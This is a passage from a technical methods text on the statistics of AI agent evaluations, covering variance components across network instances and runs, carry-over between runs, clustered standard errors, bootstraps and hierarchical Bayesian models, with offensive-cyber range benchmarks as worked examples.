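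Jiang and colleagues ran each model only once on each instance, and they state that this cannot measure variation between repeated runs. However, they collected two more runs by Kimi-K3 on every instance, with the same task information, as possible training data. After they removed faulty records, 2,215 of these runs remained, so at least 1,067 instances still have both runs. The share of these pairs in which both runs succeeded would be enough to separate instance variance from run variance for this model.

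*CyberPersistBench* (2026) includes 65 tasks that span several hosts, and which agent did better on them depended on how the hosts were connected. Because of this interaction between agent and instance, an average over layouts would depend on how many of each kind the benchmark contained. The benchmark also counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which conceals the variation between runs that three attempts could otherwise reveal.

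Other projects randomise features without reporting a variance for them. MHBench, introduced in *Incalmo* (2025), has 40 networks, 30 of them with layouts generated by an algorithm. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), which tests automated defenders, comes closest to a full random draw. Before each episode, the software randomly chooses whether simulated users are active, which of two strategies the attacker follows, and which of three minor hosts is removed. If the evaluators record these choices, they can estimate the average effect of each one without repeating any exact combination. The defenders are deterministic, so any differences between episodes with the same settings must originate outside the defender.

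Repeats and random instances may be rare because networks are expensive. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI systems for penetration testing, describes networks of several hosts as relatively expensive to build and maintain. Automation may be lowering that cost. Jiang and colleagues needed about 26 minutes of machine time per accepted instance, including time spent on rejected candidates, while a median run by Kimi-K3 took 45 minutes. The 26 minutes exclude the one-time work of preparing the parts. They accepted only networks on which a guided AI agent completed the route. Kimi-K3 later completed 12 of 150 rejected networks, so this filter also removes some usable networks, perhaps the harder ones.

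### What snapshots and fresh builds leave in the instance component

Restoring the same snapshot before every run removes the instance component. Rebuilding the network from a fixed script each time leaves a component that is probably small, which comes from whatever the script doesn't control, such as the order in which services start. If the script also randomises the layout and credentials, the component includes the effects of that randomisation.

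The evaluator can combine the two methods to measure the component. They build each network with random settings, save a snapshot before any agent touches it, and restore that snapshot for a second run. Twelve networks with two runs each would take 24 runs, as many as the constructed range experiment. If each run uses a new scaffold seed, the run component includes the variation between seeds.

If background users act at random after the evaluator restores the snapshot, their effect counts as run variance, although most people would consider them part of the environment. If the snapshot stores a fixed schedule of their actions, the effect counts as instance variance instead. The sizes of the two components therefore depend partly on what the evaluator saves.

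Reactive parts of the environment are harder to hold constant. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a private benchmark, includes monitoring tools that respond to the agent and simulated employees whose wariness varies with their role. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares attackers with and without AI defenders on the same infrastructure, which makes the defender's presence a fixed effect. But an AI defender also samples tokens, and its actions depend on what the attacker does. Run variance on a defended range therefore includes the randomness of both agents, so higher variance than on an undefended range doesn't necessarily mean the attacker has become less consistent.

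Other parts of the setup can also change even when the network is restored. Microsoft warns that agent software can update itself between a Tuesday run and a Thursday run, sometimes changing the instructions it gives the model. The evaluator would then have used two scaffold versions without knowing it. Microsoft advises fixing versions where possible and recording the operating system, tools, model and agent software with every result.

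### When one run helps the next

All these calculations assume that runs are independent once the instance is fixed. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report a case where they were not. The researchers, at the policy institute RAND, tested Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 on hacking challenges that people had attempted in an earlier study. One model used progress that another had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. This effect of one run on a later one is called *carry-over*.

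Carry-over can badly distort a success rate. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of finishing a range, but the first finish leaves the network open and every later run succeeds. Ten runs without a reset would then produce 7.7 finishes on average instead of 3. The standard deviation of the number of finishes would also be almost twice what the binomial formula predicts for that average, so the usual confidence interval would be too narrow and centred on the wrong rate.

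Traces left by earlier runs can make the estimated instance component too small or too large. Suppose each instance hosts two runs, and traces of the first always give the second a head start of 4 steps. The mean square for runs then rises by 4²/2 = 8, while the mean square for instances stays the same because every instance mean rises by 2 steps. The instance component is half the difference between the two mean squares, so its estimate falls by 4, which was the entire instance component in the constructed experiment. But if the second run continues from where the first stopped and gets little further, the two scores will be almost equal. The run component will then look too small, and the first run's luck will be counted as a property of the instance.

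When models take turns on the same system, the later one may get credit for the earlier one's work. Randomising the order stops this from always favouring the same model, but it leaves the scores too high and adds noise. A full reset before every run is better. Mahmud and colleagues gave each run a newly built, isolated environment for this reason. The evaluator should also clear any notes that the scaffold keeps between sessions, because these could carry progress over even after the network is reset.

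The evaluator can check whether resets work by recording run order and comparing the first and second runs on each instance. With 12 pairs and a run variance of 9, the average difference has a standard error of √(2 × 9/12), or about 1.2 steps. This check would probably detect a 4-step head start in the second runs but could easily miss a 1-step head start.

Carry-over is sometimes worth measuring. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents may quickly exploit real systems that have been only partly repaired after an earlier attack. An evaluator can test this by saving one snapshot of the clean network and another after an intrusion, then starting half of the runs from each. The starting state is then a fixed effect, and each run still begins from a known state.

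## Clustered standard errors when runs share a task or a network instance

A full reset stops one run from affecting the next, but two runs on the same instance still resemble each other because both agents face the same network. A *cluster* is a group of runs that share something, such as a task or an instance. Evaluators use clustered standard errors to account for this resemblance when they compute the uncertainty of a mean.

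Clustered standard errors come from the social sciences, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposed them for language-model evaluations. The paper treats a benchmark's questions as draws from a larger, unseen population. Many benchmarks draw their questions in groups, such as several questions about one reading passage. The ordinary standard error formula would treat 16 questions about the same passage as 16 independent pieces of evidence.

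### Adding the covariances within clusters

Let *s* with subscripts *i* and *c* be score *i* in cluster *c*, with *n* scores in all and an overall mean of *s̄*. The squared standard error is then

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i (s_{ic}-\bar s)^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s)$$

The first term is the ordinary squared standard error. The second adds the product of the two scores' deviations from the mean for every pair of scores in the same cluster. This product is positive if both scores lie on the same side of the mean and negative if they lie on opposite sides. When scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary error remains. When all scores in a cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

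Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What a cluster shares | Average scores per cluster | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | A maths question, in ten languages | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The ratio depends on the size of the clusters and how alike their members are. For clusters of equal size *m* and an ICC of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb call this the Moulton factor in *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022). MGSM's ratio of 1.88 implies an ICC of only about 0.28. With the same ICC, ten runs on each network instance would also make the ordinary standard error too small by almost half.

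Miller's threefold figure came from different questions about one passage, but Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites it as if it came from repeated sampling of the same item. For repeated runs, the ratio of clustered to unclustered standard errors could be larger or smaller, depending on the ICC and the number of repeats.

### The 24 runs clustered by run, seed and instance

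In the constructed range experiment, the four runs on instance 1 averaged 19 steps, 0.83 above the overall mean, so their deviations add up to 3.3. Squaring this total gives all the squares and products for that instance at once. The squared totals for the six instances add up to 581, and dividing by 24² gives 1.01, so the standard error is 1.00 steps. (Miller's main formula uses *n* − 1 in the first term, which would give 1.02.)

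This estimate is slightly too small on average, because the formula uses the six instances' deviations from their own mean. The usual correction multiplies the variance by *G*/(*G* − 1), where *G* is the number of clusters. Here the factor is 6/5, which raises the standard error to 1.10, the same as in the analysis of variance.

The 95% interval is therefore ±2.8 steps, as before, with a *t* multiplier of 2.57. Miller's multiplier of 1.96, which suits benchmarks with hundreds of clusters, would give only ±2.0 with the uncorrected error. If the instance means are normally distributed, such an interval contains the true mean about 87% of the time instead of 95%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, similarly concluded that accurate intervals for texts grouped by author require adjusting both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom.

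The result depends heavily on the level at which the evaluator clusters.

| Clustered by | Clusters | Corrected standard error | *t* multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run (no clustering) | 24 | 0.77 | 2.07 | ±1.6 |
| Scaffold seed | 12 | 0.92 | 2.20 | ±2.0 |
| Instance | 6 | 1.10 | 2.57 | ±2.8 |

Clustering by seed leaves out the products of residuals from runs that used different seeds on the same instance. Those products are positive on average if instances differ in difficulty, so the standard error is too small. Clustering by instance includes every pair of runs that share an instance, and therefore every pair that share a seed. The evaluator should therefore cluster at the highest level sampled at random. In simulations that MacKinnon and colleagues describe, clustering at too fine a level produced many false positives, and the problem worsened as the sample grew with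 the number of clusters fixed.

Clustering at a higher level than necessary leaves fewer degrees of freedom, which widens the confidence interval. If the six instances ran on two physical servers, clustering by server would leave 1 degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7 for a 95% interval. The evaluator would do better to spread the instances over more servers.

### One standard error, many possible splits

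The clustered standard error uses only the instance totals, and every source of variation contributes to those totals. Many combinations of variance components therefore give the same standard error of 1.10.

This is an advantage when the evaluator only wants an interval for the mean, since the interval doesn't depend on splitting the variance correctly. But the evaluator can't use the interval to plan the next experiment. Suppose the run component is 9. An instance component of 5 with no seed component and a seed component of 10 with no instance component both give an error of 1.10. Drawing four seeds per instance instead of two would lower the error to 1.01 if the instance component is 5, and to 0.78 if the seed component is 10.

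### When clustering is warranted

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that whether to cluster depends on the study's design and can't be determined from the data alone. Clustering is warranted if the researcher sampled some clusters from a larger population or assigned treatments to whole clusters. If neither is true, the paper advises against clustering, even when it would change the result. An example is a simulated population of 100 clusters, all of which appear in the data. The clustered standard errors were more than ten times the ordinary ones, but confidence intervals based on the ordinary ones had the right coverage.

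Whether to cluster the 24 runs by instance depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. An evaluator who drew the six instances from a range generator and wants to describe what the generator produces should cluster by instance. If the six instances are copies of a client's only six sites, the evaluator has seen the whole population, so differences between sites add no uncertainty to the mean. Its standard error then falls to 0.74, which comes only from variation across seeds and runs.

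When a sample includes most of a small population of clusters, the usual clustered standard error is too large, because the choice of clusters adds little variation. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, examined samples of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories. Only ten of the repositories have at least five tasks. When Qiu drew five tasks from each of eight of those ten, the scores varied 4% less than with 40 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

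If an evaluator compares two scaffolds by running version A on three network instances and version B on the other three, each version has only three clusters, however many runs the evaluator does.

If both versions run on every instance, the evaluator can apply Miller's formula to the differences between the versions. In the crossed design, A led B by 6, 5, −3, 0, 2 and 2 steps on the six instances. The clustered error of the average lead is 1.22 steps. With the correction it is 1.34, the same as the result from the interaction mean square. Treating the runs as independent would give 1.53. The clustered error is smaller here because both versions ran on the same instances.

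### Resampling tasks, instances and runs

Some results have no simple formula for their standard error. The bootstrap estimates it by drawing new samples from the data with replacement, recalculating the result each time and measuring how much it varies. A *cluster bootstrap* draws whole clusters. For the 24 runs, it draws six times from the six instances, perhaps taking instance 3 twice and instance 5 not at all, and includes all four of an instance's runs each time it is drawn. The standard deviation of the resampled means approaches 1.00, the value Miller's formula gives without the correction.

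A *hierarchical bootstrap* also resamples within each cluster. When the clusters are tasks, some tasks appear more than once in a resample, others drop out, and the runs of each chosen task are resampled too. AISI used 1,000 such resamples for its cyber time horizons. A time horizon here is the task length, measured in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's inner and outer bands cover the middle 50% and 95% of the resulting horizons.

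AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time within the 2.5-million-token limit, so no resample can contain a failure by that model on a long task. GPT-5.5 always completed five of the six. About 37% of resamples leave out the other task, and in those GPT-5.5 also has no failures on long tasks. With so few failures to show where reliability drops, the horizon could be very long, which explains the large upper error bars. AISI warns that a bigger sample could include long tasks that are harder or easier for AI.

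The hierarchical bootstrap can overstate the uncertainty. Chance variation between runs already contributes to the differences between instance means, and resampling the runs adds it again. For the 24 runs, drawing instances and then runs gives a standard error of 1.15, and drawing instances, seeds and runs gives 1.21. The double counting matters less with many runs per instance, because chance then affects the instance means less. This is consistent with Anglin's simulations, in which the hierarchical bootstrap was more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when each person wrote a moderate number of texts, but overstated the uncertainty when each wrote only a few.

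### Why a handful of clusters is too few

A bootstrap can only resample the clusters in the data. If one network in ten is exceptionally hard, a sample of six instances has a 53% chance of containing no hard ones, and then no resample will contain one either. The resampled means also vary too little, by a factor of √((*G* − 1)/*G*), which is 0.91 for six clusters and 0.71 for two. With a single cluster, every resample has the same mean, so the interval has no width. Miller's formula also gives zero, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Ten runs from one snapshot therefore have a clustered standard error of zero, which an evaluator should report as "cannot be estimated".

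Qiu measured how often nominal 95% intervals from a cluster bootstrap contained the score on the full set. One test used 100 maths problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants from each template. The other used 40 SWE-bench tasks. The third column below shows the coverage predicted by the simple theory for normally distributed cluster means, with a multiplier of 1.96 and no correction.

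| Clusters in the sample | Measured coverage | Predicted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 templates | 97% | 94% |
| 20 templates | 93% | 93% |
| 10 templates | 85% | 90% |
| 8 repositories | 91% | 89% |
| 4 repositories | 82% | 81% |
| 2 repositories | 53% | 60% |
| 1 repository | 0% | 0% |

The theory does not account for details of Qiu's sampling, such as the fixed mix of difficulty levels, but its predictions are still close. Adding tasks from the same two repositories would not help much.

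More complicated analyses may need even more clusters. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) had 40 clusters, and its bootstrap intervals, which should have covered a whole family of results together 95% of the time, did so only 91–94% of the time. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) applied a hierarchical bootstrap to conversations from only five pairings of models. The intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as those that treated the conversations as independent, but with five clusters they may well still be too narrow.

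Evaluators can use simulation to check whether a task bootstrap is accurate enough for their own design. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a task bootstrap with between 10 and 100 tasks and describes it as an approximation that improves as tasks are added. To test whether the approximation is good enough, the researchers simulate data with a known answer and the same number of tasks.

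### An objection to large-sample intervals

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects to Miller's approach for small evaluations. Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent draws is approximately normal. In simulations with pass/fail scores, the 95% intervals covered the true success rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 independent questions. With small clustered data sets, both the clustered intervals and the bootstrap had coverage below 95%. Only a Bayesian model with a term for clusters had the right coverage at every size.

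That comparison favours the Bayesian model, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the distributions the model assumed, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally had coverage no worse than the CLT-based intervals.

The objection is most persuasive when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs on AISI's hardest range, so any standard error computed from the scores is zero, and the interval has zero width even with a larger multiplier. When Bowyer and colleagues used *t* multipliers to compare two models' success rates, coverage improved, but with very few questions the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide.

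Step counts cause less trouble, especially when the evaluator averages several runs per instance. The clustered interval of ±2.8 steps is reasonable if the instance means are roughly normal, but less so if every run finished at 32 steps on some instances and stopped early on others.

### Remedies for few clusters

The easiest remedy is to take the multiplier from the *t* distribution. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested agents five times on each of 15 tasks, clustered the standard errors by task, and used 14 degrees of freedom. The researchers still call their intervals approximate and treat them as descriptions of those 15 tasks.

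Other remedies change the variance estimate. The *bias-reduced* estimator, also called CV2 or CR2, enlarges each cluster's deviations to compensate for that cluster's influence on the mean. The *cluster jackknife*, or CV3, leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the result changes. For the balanced 24 runs, both give the same 1.10 as the usual correction, but they differ when clusters are unequal. Suppose one instance hosts 14 of the 24 runs and the other five host 2 each, every run has a new seed, and the true components are 4, 2 and 9. The table compares the true standard error with the square root of each method's average variance estimate.

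| | Standard error of the mean, in steps |
|---|---|
| True value | 1.40 |
| Usual correction | 0.94 |
| Bias-reduced | 1.15 |
| Cluster jackknife | 1.50 |

The large instance pulls the overall mean towards its own mean, so its deviation looks small. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the jackknife usually gives the most reliable tests, though it is sometimes too cautious. In this example, the evaluator could also average the six instance means with equal weight, which lowers the true standard error to 1.21.

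Leaving out one cluster at a time shows how much the result depends on each. The mean of the 24 runs is 18.2. It falls to 17.4 without instance 3 and rises to 18.8 without instance 5, so no single instance dominates. AISI did a similar check on its time-horizon trend. Before Mythos Preview, it estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model changed the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

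The *wild cluster bootstrap* tests a hypothesis, such as a true mean of 16 steps. It calculates each run's deviation from 16, then randomly reverses the signs of all the deviations in a cluster or none of them, with equal probability. Repeating this many times shows how large the test statistic tends to be when the hypothesis is true. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using it alongside other methods in most cases. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026), a study with 22 task clusters, the bootstrap raised a p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which did not change the conclusion.

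Six clusters allow only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs. Reversing every sign leaves the size of the statistic unchanged, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/64, or 3.1%, and the next is 6.3%. The test can therefore reject a hypothesised mean at the 5% level only if all six instance means lie on the same side of it. For the 24 runs, the resulting interval is 15 to 22 steps, compared with 15.3 to 21.0 from the *t* distribution. With five clusters, the lowest possible p-value is 6.3%, so no result can be significant at the 5% level.

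Qiu points out that all these remedies rely on the clusters in the sample, so none of them works with only one. Qiu instead takes the ICC, ρ, from earlier results and multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For SWE-bench, the results of ten earlier systems were enough to restore coverage to 94–95%, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository. The borrowed value suits a typical system better than an unusual one, since the ICC between repositories ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90% of systems. Coverage also fell to as low as 76% when the score was whether any of 16 attempts succeeded.

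An evaluator with only one range instance could use an estimate of the instance variance from earlier models' runs on several instances of the same kind. Those runs would have to cover enough instances to estimate the variance well. The constructed experiment would be a poor source because its instance variance estimate of 4 has a standard error of 5.

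## Hierarchical models fitted to pass/fail results

A clustered standard error gives an interval for the mean but does not separate the sources of variation. A hierarchical model separates them by giving each level of the design its own effects and estimating how much those effects vary. The nested analysis of variance does this for step counts. For pass/fail results, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's framework and software package for fitting such models to tests of language models and agents.

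### A logistic model of one run

The model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, 1 means 73%, and −3 means about 5%. If a run uses scaffold version *s* on instance *i* of task *t*, its chance *p* of finishing is given by

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + \gamma_s + u_t + a_{i(t)}$$

A task could be one range design, and its instances are the copies built from it. The scaffold effect γ is fixed. The task effect *u* and instance effect *a* are random, normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ²ᵤ and σ²ₐ. An evaluator who draws scaffold seeds can add a random effect for them in the same way.

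The formula has no residual term because each trial's result is already random, passing with probability *p*. Effects add up in log-odds but not in percentage points. An instance that is 1 log-odds unit easier raises a 50% chance of passing to 73%, but a 5% chance to only about 12%.

HiBayES fits the model by Bayesian methods. The evaluator first chooses a *prior* for every unknown quantity, including the standard deviations. A prior is a probability distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data. The software combines the priors with the results to produce the *posterior*, the distribution of plausible values given those results, and draws thousands of samples from it.

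### Partial pooling

Suppose both runs on one instance succeed. Estimating that instance's success rate from its own runs gives 100%, which is hardly credible. Using the average over all instances ignores the two successes. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that draws each instance's estimate towards the overall mean, more strongly when the instance has few runs.

For success rates, a simple version gives the instance's own *K* runs a weight of

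$$w = \frac{K}{K + \text{variance within instances} / \text{variance between instances}}$$

If the average success rate is 30% and a fifth of the variance lies between instances, the variance within instances is 4 times the variance between them. Two successes in two runs then get a weight of 2/(2 + 4), which moves the estimate from 30% to 53%. Twenty successes in twenty runs get a weight of 20/(20 + 4), which moves it to 88%. A logistic model adjusts estimates in much the same way, but on the log-odds scale.

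The weight depends on how much the instances differ, which the model has to estimate from the same data. The model pools instances almost completely when they differ little and hardly at all when they differ a lot. An error in the estimated variance between instances therefore affects every instance's estimate.

### The GAIA example

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate the framework on GAIA's 165 tasks, with up to 10 attempts per task in each setting. They test whether a higher reasoning-effort setting, which lets a model think for longer before it acts, improves success at each of GAIA's three difficulty levels.

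| Model | Attempts |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 4,664 |
| o1 | 4,632 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,565 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 789 |
| Total | 11,650 |

On most tasks, the AI models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. The binomial version of the hierarchical model sets the success rate by a formula with effects for AI model, difficulty, reasoning and task. The beta-binomial version lets each rate deviate from the formula at random, and it fitted better by WAIC, a measure of how well a model should predict new data. Both versions include a task effect that all the AI models share, so the extra spread lies in particular combinations of AI model, task and reasoning setting. For example, a task may be easy for o1 but hard for o3-mini.

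More reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and helped o1 on all but the hardest tasks. Luettgau and colleagues also treat the WAIC comparison as evidence for a reasoning effect, because the beta-binomial model with that effect beat a binomial model without it. But those models differ in their distribution as well as in the reasoning effect. Comparing two beta-binomial models, with and without the reasoning effect, would be a cleaner test.

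The fitted model also produced estimates of the effect of reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview, which ran only without extra reasoning. The researchers found these effects indistinguishable from zero, as they expected. The runs contain no information about how the two models would respond to more reasoning, so these estimates come from the prior and the rest of the fitted model. A hierarchical model can return an estimate and an interval for a quantity that the design doesn't identify.

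The example does not include a scaffold effect. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a model's estimated ability partly reflects its scaffold if scaffolds add variance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) provides data with both factors, crossing models with scaffolds on 53 GAIA tasks from the easiest level and 86 from the middle level.

### Why the run variance is a convention

A logistic model can also describe a run by a hidden score. The run finishes if the sum of μ, the effects and a random disturbance is above zero. To match the formula for log-odds, the disturbance must follow the standard logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. On this scale, the share of variance between instances of one task is

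$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + 3.29}$$

An instance variance of 1 gives an ICC of 1/4.29, or 23%, and attributes the other 77% to the runs. But the 3.29 was not estimated from data. Pass/fail results show only whether the hidden score was above zero, so doubling μ, every effect and the disturbance would produce the same results. Statisticians therefore fix the variance of the disturbance, which sets the unit for μ and the effects.

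In the constructed step-count experiment, the run variance of 9 squared steps was estimated from repeated runs. In a logistic model, the run variance is always 3.29, so the runs' share changes only when the estimates for the other levels change. Suppose a new version of an AI model samples more erratically, so that its disturbance has twice the standard deviation, while the instances affect its hidden score as before. The run variance in the fitted model would still be 3.29, and the estimated instance variance would fall to a quarter of its previous value, as though the networks had become more alike.

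The results can inform the ratio of instance variance to run variance only if some instances host repeated runs. With one run per instance, Bayesian software will still report an instance share. One prior that HiBayES uses for the standard deviation of task effects has a median of 0.34. An evaluator who used that prior for instances, with one run on each, would get an instance share of about 3% almost regardless of the results.

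### The same effect on the probability scale

The variance split can also use success rates directly, as in the earlier calculations for single runs on fresh networks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) takes this approach, which requires no assumption about a hidden score or the shape of the distribution of success rates.

The two scales can give quite different shares. In the table, the instance standard deviation stays at 1 in log-odds and only the average difficulty changes. Each row's success rate is an average over the normal distribution of instance effects.

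| μ in log-odds | Average success rate | Instance share, log-odds scale | Instance share, probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| −1 | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| −3 | 7% | 23% | 7% |
| −5 | 1% | 23% | 2% |

The instances vary by the same amount in every row. But when nearly every run fails, even a large difference in log-odds changes the success rate by only a few points, an effect much smaller than the coin-flip variance. The table is symmetrical, so a 93% success rate also gives a 7% share.

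This complicates comparisons between models. If a weak model finishes 7% of runs and its successor 50%, the instance share on the probability scale more than doubles even though the differences between the networks haven't changed. This may partly explain the gap between GPT-4o's and GPT-5's ICCs on GAIA's hardest level, where GPT-4o rarely succeeded.

The probability scale is the right one for planning runs because it gives the variance of the success rate directly. The log-odds scale is better for comparing how much instances matter to different models, provided that the instances' effects are additive in log-odds. A share of variance means little unless it is reported with its scale and the average success rate.

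### The beta-binomial model and its concentration

The beta-binomial version draws each success rate θ from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. It has a mean *p* and a concentration, which Luettgau and colleagues call φ and others call κ:

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}\big(p\kappa,\ (1-p)\kappa\big), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{\kappa+1}$$

When the concentration κ is high, the success rates lie close to *p* and the model approaches an ordinary binomial model. When it is low, most rates lie near 0 or 1, as on GAIA. Dividing Var(θ) by the total variance *p*(1 − *p*) gives an ICC of 1/(κ + 1), which doesn't change with the average success rate. The logistic model with normal effects implies a lower ICC at extreme success rates, so the two models predict different ICCs when an agent gets much better.

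A concentration of 1 gives an ICC of 0.5, close to the value for the coding agents' runs. Wang also found that a beta distribution fits the observed success rates well on many benchmarks.

The concentration κ determines how much information repeated runs add. When two runs in a group have a correlation of 1/(κ + 1), ten runs give as much information as 10/(1 + 9/(κ + 1)) independent runs. That is 9.2 runs if κ is 100, 5.5 if κ is 10, and 1.8 if κ is 1. A binomial model treats all ten as independent, so its intervals are too narrow.

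Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, measured the consequences on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. They started with a Rasch model, in which the log-odds of success are an agent's ability minus a task's difficulty, and added a single concentration parameter shared by all combinations of agent and task. This markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995 between rankings, but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. The simpler model is therefore nearly as good for ranking agents, but it could mislead a reader about whether the first-placed agent is really better than the second.

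Both researchers also worked on *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark that gave ten small models 95 known software flaws to find again, in four identical passes under each of two conditions. When a model found a flaw in any of the four passes, it missed that flaw in at least one other pass 62% of the time. Together with the average success rate of a single pass, this implies that differences between identical passes accounted for between a third and a half of the total pass/fail variance.

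A single concentration parameter, κ, can't divide variance among several levels. If the runs in each group share an instance and a scaffold seed, κ measures how alike those runs are but doesn't separate the seed's contribution from the instance's. Estimating κ also requires repeated runs in each group. Using one value for all agents is a strong assumption. In a model without difficulty effects, the ICCs for GAIA's hardest level correspond to a κ of 2.3 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for GPT-5.

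### NIST's variance decomposition

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for these methods in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). They use generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes the logistic model with random effects. They tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages).

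The mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions outside the benchmark. Averaging several trials per question gave wider intervals, and the plain average over questions gave the widest. The mixed model's accuracy estimates were similar to the others. Its added precision comes from extra assumptions about how question difficulty is distributed, and NIST claims this benefit only for models that specify the distribution correctly.

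The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the difficulty labels given by the question writers were only weakly related to the models' results. Environment instances could also be harder or easier than their designers intended, and an evaluator would see this only by estimating their difficulty from runs.

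NIST illustrates the variance decomposition with two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One asks questions about small tables of data, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than logic questions, but their performance varied more between table questions than between logic questions. On the probability scale, each finding implies the other, because tasks with the same average have the same total variance, so less variance within questions means more between them.

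The difference is still useful to an evaluator. A model that fails 17% of table questions is probably failing the same ones each time, so the evaluator could find and study them. Failures on the logic questions are harder to predict.

NIST could measure this because 22 models answered the same large sets of questions. A range test may have only two or three instances from which to estimate how much instances differ.

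### Four methods compared

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compares four methods: ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples individual items, a cluster bootstrap, and hierarchical Bayesian models. Two of its three cases use question-and-answer benchmarks, and the third uses an agentic benchmark and varies the amount of data.

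The two methods that ignore grouping produced biased estimates of performance, which could make models look significantly different when they aren't. The cluster bootstrap accounts for grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as the cluster bootstrap's.

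This may be partly because logistic models behave badly in small resamples. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) refitted a logistic model to 1,000 resamples of 20 items. One effect had a p-value of 0.025 in the ordinary analysis but 0.18 in the bootstrap, although it kept the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples. In a small fraction of the resamples, one outcome was almost absent, which made the standard error unstable. A prior prevents this instability by ruling out extreme effects.

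But a stable estimate can still be inaccurate. Suppose the true effect of reasoning is 0.8 in log-odds, and an ordinary estimate gives 0.8 with all the data and 0.4 with a small part of it. A prior that shrinks both estimates to a quarter of their size gives 0.2 and 0.1. The estimate is now a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data, but both shrunken values are further from the truth than either original.

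Stability can also come from pooling across tasks and models, and in that case it would be a real improvement. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could simulate data with a known effect and count how often each method's interval contains it. The paper reports less bias for the hierarchical models on the question-and-answer benchmarks, but its main result on the agentic benchmark concerns stability. The paper is also meant to encourage the use of hierarchical models, which it supplies in the HiBayES package, so an independent test would be useful.

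### What "fewer than 20 data points" can mean

Luettgau and colleagues claim that HiBayES gives robust estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their agentic example has 10 attempts per task and setting, but 11,650 attempts in total, or about 70 per task. Partial pooling works well in this situation because the estimate for one task can draw on 164 other tasks.

How precisely a variance component can be estimated depends mainly on the number of groups at that level. A model fitted to 11,650 attempts on 165 tasks at three difficulty levels has plenty of data for estimating the variance between tasks, but very little for estimating the variance between difficulty levels.

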